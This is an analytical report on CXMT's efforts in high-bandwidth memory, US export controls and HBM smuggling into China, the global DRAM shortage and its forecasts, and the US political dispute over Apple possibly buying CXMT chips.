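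According to Zuhair's *China’s Largest Memory Manufacturer, CXMT, Plans to Allocate a “Large Chunk”*, the Korean newspaper MK reported that CXMT planned to move 20% of its production, or about 60,000 wafers, to HBM3. That shift would be much faster than SemiAnalysis expects, since it doesn't forecast CXMT reaching that share until the end of 2028.

CXMT's filings fit the slower forecast better. DDR and LPDDR made up about 99% of its revenue in 2025, and the prospectus lists no HBM project. The prospectus is weaker evidence than the revenue, though, because CXMT has good reason not to advertise HBM. In 2024 it expected Washington to put it on the Entity List and stockpiled years' worth of machines, according to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), but the listing didn't come.

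Even 30,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 now looks optimistic. In late October, Reuters' sources said CXMT would start producing HBM3E within two months, in limited quantities. Downing reported on 25 November that no Chinese maker was yet producing HBM in volume.

### From HBM3 to HBM3E

Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* reported that CXMT had delayed its HBM3 to the second half of 2026. TrendForce attributed the delay in mass production to technical barriers and "localization mandates", presumably requirements to use Chinese suppliers. In June, Wang and colleagues thought CXMT was increasingly likely to skip HBM3 and focus on HBM3E, which its customers would want for their 2027 chips.

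At the end of August, The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had begun making HBM3E in small quantities. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* calls this "risk production", meaning a trial run on the production line before the product is fully proven. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head and the Beijing chip designer Cambricon were testing the memory and could use it in products in 2027, when CXMT plans to expand production.

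CXMT has since sent customers two versions, one with changes meant to improve yields. One of Reuters' sources said the memory performed more like SK hynix's HBM3 than its HBM3E in tests, and would probably cost more than comparable foreign products.

The larger increases depend on new capacity. In Counterpoint Research's *CXMT’s blockbuster debut in Shanghai sets stage for next test* (2026), research director MS Hwang says that CXMT aims to produce HBM from the end of 2026 and that its new Shanghai fab is geared towards AI chips, including HBM. That fab should start in 2027, so it can't add much output before 2028. Packaging may be less of an obstacle. Wang and colleagues point out that CXMT can work with Chinese packaging companies such as Tongfu, and that export controls restrict packaging less than chipmaking.

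Samsung, SK hynix and Micron are already mass-producing HBM4. The two Korean companies also sent customers samples of its successor, HBM4E, in May and June, according to The Investor, a Korean business news site. An HBM3E stack has 1,024 data lines, each carrying up to 9.6 gigabits a second. HBM4E has twice as many lines, and its makers have announced speeds of up to 16 gigabits a second for each:

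HBM3E: 1,024 × 9.6 ÷ 8 ≈ 1,230 gigabytes a second

HBM4E: 2,048 × 16 ÷ 8 ≈ 4,100 gigabytes a second

SK hynix began mass-producing HBM3E in 2024, so comparing products by name puts CXMT about two years behind. The Investor cites people familiar with CXMT who estimate the gap at three to five years. That estimate seems fairer, because if CXMT's HBM3E performs like HBM3, it is better compared with SK hynix's HBM3, which went into mass production in 2022.

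### The December 2024 ban

On 2 December 2024 the United States announced a ban on selling advanced HBM to China and gave companies until 31 December to comply. The ban covers HBM2E and everything newer, and applies to Samsung and SK hynix as well as Micron. Their Chinese customers couldn't switch to a local supplier, since China had no real HBM production.

The weeks between the announcement and the deadline let China build a large stockpile. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks in that time. Including earlier sales and shipments from other suppliers, China obtained a total of 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. In trade talks in 2025, Chinese officials asked Washington to relax the limits on HBM, but not those on lithography machines.

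Some foreign HBM still reaches China. US rules restrict chip packages based on the processor, not the memory attached to it. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a report by The Information on a smuggler who has Korean HBM attached to processors too weak for data-centre use. Couriers carry the packages from Hong Kong into mainland China, where workshops melt the solder, remove the memory and throw the processors away. Many stacks crack or warp on the way. A broker in Shenzhen said that one HBM3E unit now costs about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. The report shows that the route exists, but it relies heavily on anonymous dealers and gives no volumes.

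Chinese AI chips have become more expensive as a result. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) relays reports that Huawei raised the price of its Ascend 950DT card by 20% to 50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255). Cambricon raised the price of its next chip by 20% to 30%. Popa's *CXMT to start AI memory production* (2026) says Cambricon's latest sales then missed expectations as chip supply tightened.

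According to Stan, Huawei has told some customers that its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, will run largely on Samsung and SK hynix memory, and has asked some of them to find the memory themselves. Huawei therefore probably doesn't expect CXMT to supply enough HBM soon. SK hynix says it hasn't supplied Huawei since 2020.

### How many Ascend chips CXMT could supply

Suppose CXMT does reach 30,000 HBM wafers a month. With a die of 114 mm², each wafer holds:

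70,686 ÷ 114 − 942 ÷ √228 = 620 − 62 = 558 dies

At a 35% yield, about 195 of the dies on each wafer work, enough for 24 eight-high stacks, of which about 17 survive stacking. The 30,000 wafers a month provide roughly 510,000 stacks. The stockpile figures imply that an Ascend 910C needs eight stacks, so this is enough for about 64,000 chips a month, or 770,000 a year.

CXMT's die could be larger than 114 mm², because its DRAM is less dense than SK hynix's. Tripling the area of CXMT's own DDR5 die gives 201 mm². A die that size wouldn't fit the usual footprint, but Wang and colleagues expect Huawei and CXMT to use a custom, nonstandard design.

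| | 114 mm² die | 201 mm² die |
|---|---|---|
| Dies per wafer | 558 | 305 |
| Working stacks per wafer | 17 | 9 |
| Stacks a month | 510,000 | 280,000 |
| Ascend 910Cs a month | 64,000 | 35,000 |

At 16 gigabytes a stack, CXMT would make between 4.5 million and 8.2 million gigabytes of HBM a month. Micron would make about 102 million from the 94,000 HBM wafers assumed earlier, so CXMT's output would be 4% to 8% of Micron's.

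Better yields would help CXMT more than the extra wafers it plans for 2027. If CXMT matched SK hynix's 70% yield, the same 30,000 wafers would supply nearly three times as many chips.

Most of the memory from wafers started in December 2026 would go into 2027 chips. For 2026 itself, Patel and colleagues forecast that CXMT would make about 2 million stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. The research group Epoch AI has a similar estimate in its breakdown of Huawei's 2026 production:

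| Chip | Number | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably similar to LPDDR |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and XMC, YMTC's subsidiary |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

The figure of 240,000 may be too high, because no Chinese maker had HBM in volume by late November. But Huawei may have another source. Downing reports, without naming the manufacturer, that Huawei is shipping its own HBM. According to すまほん!!'s *米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計* (2026), a Japanese news report, Huawei plans to present a paper on its own HBM design at a chip conference in February 2027.

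Half of Huawei's chips, the 950PRs, don't use conventional HBM, and Epoch thinks CXMT could be supplying their memory. CXMT's large commodity capacity may therefore already be helping China make AI chips. The 950PR can read only 1.6 terabytes a second from its memory, compared with 4 terabytes for the 950DT. Huawei designed the 950PR to process users' prompts, which takes a lot of calculation but relatively little memory traffic. Generating the answer needs more memory bandwidth because the chip has to read the model's weights repeatedly.

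Epoch estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even with its stockpile and smuggled memory. With only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

### Profit against AI memory

CXMT has had commercial reasons to make little HBM. Wang and colleagues wrote in June that commodity DRAM had much higher margins than CXMT's HBM and delivered more than three times as many bits per wafer, even before allowing for CXMT's poor HBM yields. They still expect CXMT to make more HBM, under pressure from a government that wants China to be self-sufficient in AI computing.

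The rise in the black-market price of HBM may have reduced this conflict. At CXMT's estimated third-quarter prices, a G4 wafer of commodity DRAM brings in about $21,400. An HBM wafer yields 9 to 17 working stacks, so CXMT would have to charge between $1,250 and $2,300 a stack to earn the same revenue. That would have been unrealistic when smuggled HBM3E cost several hundred dollars, but it is realistic at $4,000, even though CXMT's stacks are slower and hold less data.

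Huawei wouldn't pay a broker's price for scarce smuggled parts if it were buying hundreds of thousands of stacks, and CXMT would also have to cover the cost of stacking and packaging. Still, the state may not have to push as hard as it would have a year ago. Alibaba, whose cloud business is a CXMT shareholder, also has a direct interest because its chip unit needs HBM.

Making more HBM would leave CXMT fewer wafers for other DRAM. SemiAnalysis forecasts that CXMT will add capacity for 80,000 wafers a month in 2028, with 45,000 going to HBM and 35,000 to commodity DRAM.

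## The memory shortage and who buys CXMT's chips

CXMT's growth will ease the memory shortage a little, but the company is too small to end it. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to ship 12% of the world's DRAM bits in 2027, and they expect total supply to fall short of demand by a percentage in the low to mid teens. To cover a 13% shortfall alone, CXMT would have to ship more than twice as much memory as they forecast. CXMT also sells most of its chips to Chinese customers, and American politics makes many foreign buyers wary.

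### Why memory is short

Demand for memory from AI servers grew faster than supply, according to *Why the memory market is still tight* (2026), an analysis by the market research firm IDC. Running AI models at scale also turned out to need as much memory as training them. At the start of 2026, many people in the chip industry had expected the memory shortage to ease somewhat, because new fabs were opening and demand for phones and PCs had weakened.

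AI servers reduce the supply of other memory too, because HBM uses so many wafers. By the earlier estimate, makers used 330,000 to 500,000 of the world's roughly 2 million wafers a month for HBM in 2025. Using those HBM wafers for commodity DRAM instead would have raised its supply by a fifth to a third.

New fabs can't relieve the shortage quickly. Citrini says CXMT built a fab in only 12 months, according to TweakTown's *China's CXMT is on track to nearly match Micron's DRAM production capacity*, but its lines then need months more to reach full output. IDC thinks the leading makers are also limiting supply on purpose. After the price crashes of earlier cycles, they favour HBM and their newest nodes over making as many chips as possible.

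IDC's conclusion that memory is no longer a cyclical commodity seems too strong, and IDC warns in the same analysis that the conditions behind the price rises won't last indefinitely.

### Citrini's balance for 2030

Citrini expects the shortage to last until at least 2030. Tom's Hardware gives its forecast for that year:

| Exabytes in 2030 | Demand | Supply | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors that run AI agents | 75 | | |
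| Conventional cloud servers | 25 | | |
| Phones, PCs and other client devices | 20 | | |
| All commodity DRAM | 120 | 91.3 | 28.7 |
| HBM | 37.5 | 37.5 | 0 |
| Total | 157.5 | 128.8 | 28.7 |

The 28.7-exabyte shortage is entirely in commodity DRAM, and equals 24% of commodity demand, or 18% of demand for all DRAM. HBM supply exactly matches demand, which suggests that Citrini assumes AI chips get all the HBM they need and everyone else gets what the remaining wafers can produce. If HBM demand were about a quarter lower, the freed wafers could produce enough commodity DRAM to end the shortage.

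Third-quarter sales and prices imply that the world now buys about 51 exabytes of DRAM a year. Citrini's forecast therefore assumes that supply will grow to two and a half times that amount in about four years, while demand will roughly triple. Because demand would exceed supply, prices would rise until some buyers gave up.

The supply figure already includes CXMT's expansion. At the 3.3 terabytes per wafer estimated earlier and an 85% yield, 950,000 wafers a month would provide about 32 exabytes a year, or a third of the world's commodity DRAM, if CXMT used none of them for HBM. If CXMT only doubled its capacity, to 640,000 wafers a month, the gap would widen to about 39 exabytes. Closing Citrini's original gap with Chinese wafers would take another 850,000 a month, nearly as many as the 950,000 already counted for CXMT.

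### Memory for AI agents

Citrini's largest assumption is the 75 exabytes for processors that run AI agents, which is about one and a half times all the DRAM the world now buys in a year. An agent works in a loop in which a model on an AI chip generates the next step, an ordinary processor carries it out by running code or searching files, and the result goes back to the model. The system also has to store the KV cache, which holds the model's intermediate results for everything it has processed so far and grows with the length of the task. Otherwise it has to recalculate those results, which takes a lot of computation.

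There is little doubt that servers are moving towards more ordinary processors per AI chip, but estimates of the size of the shift differ. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* describes a move from one ordinary processor for every four AI chips towards one for each. DRAMeXchange, TrendForce's memory research site, describes a smaller shift, from one for every eight towards one for every four or somewhat more.

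Citrini's estimate of 75 exabytes for processors is twice its figure of 37.5 exabytes for HBM. That is plausible if there is one processor per AI chip, since each processor would then need twice as much memory as the AI chip has. With one processor for every four AI chips, each processor would need eight times as much as an AI chip has, which is a lot. If each needed only twice as much at that ratio, processors would need about 19 exabytes in total, and Citrini's shortage of 28.7 exabytes would become a surplus of 27.5 exabytes.

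This test leaves out processors in racks without AI chips. TrendForce (2026) reports that Nvidia and Arm have both launched such racks for agents, so the true figure could be well above 19 exabytes. Still, the 2030 shortage would disappear if demand from agents were only 38% lower than Citrini expects.

### Forecasts for the next two years

Forecasts for 2026 and 2027 are more reliable, and most show a shortage. Wang and colleagues put the shortfall at a high single-digit percentage in 2026. They expect it to get worse in 2027 even as new fabs open, and think it could last through 2028. In the Gartner report *AI Has Rewritten the Semiconductor Memory Cycle*, Masters (2026) expects DRAM to stay tight through 2030, with new capacity making little difference before 2028.

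Counterpoint Research expects the market to turn sooner. In *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 27*, Hwang (2026) named 2028 as the likely turning point, when the new fabs start up. By September, in *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 38*, Hwang (2026) expected DRAM capacity to grow by 50% from 2026 to 2028 and had brought the timetable forward by more than six months. He still thought prices were unlikely to start falling gradually for at least another 18 months.

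Counterpoint's forecast of 50% growth may be close to SemiAnalysis's. SemiAnalysis expects the four largest makers' capacity to grow 46%, from 1.86 million wafers a month at the end of 2025 to about 2.72 million at the end of 2028. But if Counterpoint is counting from the end of 2026, the comparable SemiAnalysis figure is 32%, and Counterpoint expects a lot more memory than SemiAnalysis does.

### The case for a glut

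Memory makers have often built too much in a boom. Patel and colleagues explain that most of a fab's cost is already spent by the time it opens, so its owner does better to keep running it as long as memory sells for more than the cash cost of making it. When demand falls, output therefore falls slowly, and prices have to fall a long way.

Some of today's demand may also not be real. Hwang warns that server makers could start placing duplicate orders, as phone makers did earlier in 2026. A company that needs 100 modules and doubts its suppliers may order 100 from each of two. The memory makers then build for demand of 200 modules, until the customer cancels half.

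Without false orders, demand would have to slow sharply for the shortage to end by the end of 2028. SemiAnalysis forecasts that the four makers' capacity will grow by 17% that year, and newer nodes might add 7% to the memory on each wafer, in line with the past decade. If supply is 13% short in 2027, it would catch up by the end of 2028 only if demand grew by less than about 9% that year. Citrini's 2030 figure implies demand growth of roughly 30% a year.

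Investors began to worry about such a slowdown in the autumn. The October fall in CXMT's shares cut its market value by more than 880 billion yuan (about $130 billion), according to 郑, and moved it from first to third among companies listed in mainland China. Samsung's third-quarter results also disappointed investors, although SK hynix's beat expectations.

CXMT's accounts show little sign of weaker demand so far. Its inventory grew by 37% in nine months to 39.2 billion yuan, equal to about nine months of production costs. That ratio was about the same at the end of 2025, though it looks high for a company that can't make enough chips. Customers owed CXMT only 9.3 billion yuan at the end of September, or about a week's sales, and buyers who pay that fast are probably still competing for chips.

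### Chinese customers come first

CXMT sells mostly to Chinese makers of phones, PCs and servers. It has won orders from a few international customers, but its shipments remain heavily concentrated in China, according to TrendForce. Weak phone sales have led it to shift production from phone memory towards server memory.

Phone makers are still important customers for CXMT, and they are willing to try its newest products. China Daily's *CXMT surging forward in memory race* (2026) reports that a flagship smartphone uses CXMT's LPDDR6, the successor to LPDDR5, in one of the standard's first commercial uses.

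Alibaba, which is also a shareholder, is CXMT's most important cloud customer. Wang and colleagues think that customers like Alibaba effectively guarantee CXMT's sales at home, an advantage its Korean rivals didn't have when they were growing.

The company is also negotiating long-term supply contracts with several leading customers, according to JRJ's *长鑫科技预计第四季度毛利率保持稳定，第三季度净利润环比增约19.38%* (2026), an AI-written summary of CXMT's results briefing. Contract liabilities, which are mainly advance payments from customers, rose from 0.45 billion yuan at the end of 2025 to 7.04 billion at the end of September. That is still only five or six days of revenue, so the advance payments alone would give CXMT little protection in a slump. Rivals' long-term contracts could also hurt CXMT. Hwang describes such agreements as a competitive weapon, since a buyer who has committed to Samsung for years has less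 reason to try CXMT.

Citrini expects most of the new Chinese capacity to meet China's own demand and not to relieve the global shortage. But meeting Chinese demand can also help foreign buyers, because Chinese companies can legally buy commodity DRAM from Samsung, SK hynix and Micron. When a Chinese phone maker buys a chip from CXMT instead of Samsung, Samsung has one more to sell to someone else. CXMT's growth doesn't help foreign buyers only when it meets Chinese demand that would otherwise have gone unmet. That could be a large part of the growth, since China is itself short of memory.

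### PC makers and Apple

HP, Asus and Acer have begun using CXMT's DRAM in some notebooks, according to a Nikkei report cited by TrendForce. Many large PC makers finished testing the chips around the middle of 2026. Volumes are small because CXMT keeps much of its output for Chinese customers such as Huawei. Buyers struggle to secure supplies beyond the current quarter and pay about as much as they would for Samsung's chips. HP and Acer ship the laptops to customers outside the United States, according to The Standard's *Trump Administration urges Apple not to buy memory chips from China*.

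Apple would be a much bigger customer. It buys most of its DRAM from Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix, and in June it raised the prices of MacBooks and iPads, blaming the cost of memory. *Apple reportedly seeks clearance to source CXMT chips* (Qi, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Apple was asking the US government for permission to buy from CXMT. By August, Apple had tested CXMT's chips for iPhones and MacBooks and held early talks about using them in some devices sold in China, according to *Apple testing CXMT memory chips for iPhones and MacBooks* (China Economic Review, 2026).

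CXMT might not have many chips to spare. *Apple's Bid to Source Memory From China's CXMT May Collapse* (Zafar, 2026) points out that even with American approval, Apple would have to wait behind Chinese phone makers. *Apple Sourcing iPhone 18 DRAM From CXMT Won’t Fix Supply* (Sohail, 2026) reports the view of an analyst who thinks a deal would mainly protect Apple against running out, without fixing the shortage or lowering prices. This makes sense, because any chips Apple bought from CXMT would come from another customer's share, and that customer would have to look elsewhere.

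The possibility of a deal also did not help Apple much in bargaining with its existing suppliers, who had little reason to fear losing a customer when every maker could sell all it produced. MacRumors' *Apple's Bid to Use Chinese Chipmaker as Leverage Backfires* (2026) reports that the attempt backfired.

### What American rules restrict

No American rule stops a company from buying CXMT's standard chips, according to The Next Web's *The US told Apple not to buy Chinese memory chips*. An American company needs a licence to share product information with CXMT, which it might have to do for a customised part. Apple's chief operating officer, Sabih Khan, said that memory doesn't need much customisation.

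The main official measure against CXMT is its inclusion on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, the Section 1260H list. The Pentagon first listed CXMT in January 2025, according to Evertiq's *CXMT sues Pentagon over ‘Chinese military company’ designation* (2026). In February 2026 the government published a new version without CXMT and YMTC but withdrew it the same day without explanation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Government withdraws published annual list of companies with Chinese military ties* (2026). The list the Pentagon published in June included both companies.

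The Department of Defense's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) lists CXMT because of its ties to China's industry ministry and to the agency that oversees state-owned companies. The Pentagon also finds that many others on the list, including Alibaba, contribute to China's defence industry, but it makes no such finding for CXMT.

Section 1260H itself only requires the Pentagon to publish the list, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains, but other rules build on it. Morrison Foerster (2026), another law firm, advises defence contractors to make sure they don't buy from listed companies. Since 30 June the Pentagon also can't hire a contractor that uses the same lobbyists as a listed company. Fortune (2026) reports that a judge has temporarily exempted Alibaba from this restriction.

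CXMT sued the Pentagon on 28 August to get off the list and remains on it while the case is pending. It argues that the label has damaged its reputation and business, according to The Next Web's *Chinese memory maker CXMT sues Pentagon to get off US list*. The compliance lawyer Mark Shi thinks the case will test whether broad ties to a ministry or state-asset regulator are enough to justify a listing (*CXMT joins growing list of Chinese tech firms suing US Pentagon* (2026)).

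Three weeks earlier, a judge had blocked the Pentagon from enforcing its listing of the biotech company WuXi AppTec, finding factual problems with all three of the Pentagon's reasons, according to Ropes & Gray (2026). The ruling should encourage CXMT, although its large state shareholders probably make some link to the Chinese government easier to prove.

Winning wouldn't open the American government market. From 23 December 2027, a separate law, Section 5949 of the defence act for 2023, will bar federal agencies from buying products that contain CXMT or YMTC chips. A PC maker that sells the same laptop to agencies and to the public will have to keep CXMT's chips out of it or make two versions.

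### The argument over Apple

Seven senators from both parties wrote to Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, on 29 July, urging the company not to use Chinese memory in any product (Office of Senator Schumer, 2026). They argued that Apple would come to depend on a company that Beijing could order to cut off supplies, and that Apple's approval would persuade other buyers to follow just as memory makers are investing heavily in American plants. They asked Apple to rule out CXMT and YMTC by 21 August. They also asked what technical information Apple had shared with the two companies and whether those companies had licences for the patents they use.

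Limiting the chips to devices sold in China wouldn't satisfy the senators, because once Apple had approved them, it could extend their use worldwide with a single purchasing decision. Apple could technically do this, but the coming ban on federal purchases gives it a strong reason to keep the chips out of American products. The senators' warning that subsidised Chinese factories will drive competitors out of business fits a future glut better than the present market, in which they acknowledge that CXMT sometimes charges more than its rivals.

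House members sent Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick similar appeals. John Moolenaar and George Whitesides asked him not to authorise purchases of Chinese memory (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar, Whitesides to Secretary Lutnick*, 2026). The committee's senior Democrat worried that the administration's approach would raise electronics prices and speed up the adoption of Chinese chips (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Micron, which has committed about $250 billion to plants in New York, Idaho and Virginia, also lobbied against Apple. It has an obvious commercial interest in keeping CXMT out.

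Buyers argue that they have few alternatives. Khan said the shortage forced Apple to consider every option, including pressing its current suppliers to make more in the United States. *CXMT’s blockbuster IPO will test whether China’s memory makers are ready* (Ang, 2026) reports that Cook called the surge in memory prices a "100-year flood". Makers of cars and medical devices have also asked Washington for help, but the government can offer them little soon. Kong Tuan Yuen, a researcher at the National University of Singapore, expects most global companies to use CXMT only as a secondary source, which would reduce the dependence that worries the senators.

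Lutnick said in August that the administration opposed Apple buying Chinese memory and that he had told the company so "plainly". The Next Web argues that putting CXMT on the Entity List would turn this preference into a rule, but according to the same article, Apple can still buy standard chips from YMTC, which is already on the list. Listing CXMT would hurt its supply of American machines and parts more than its sales.
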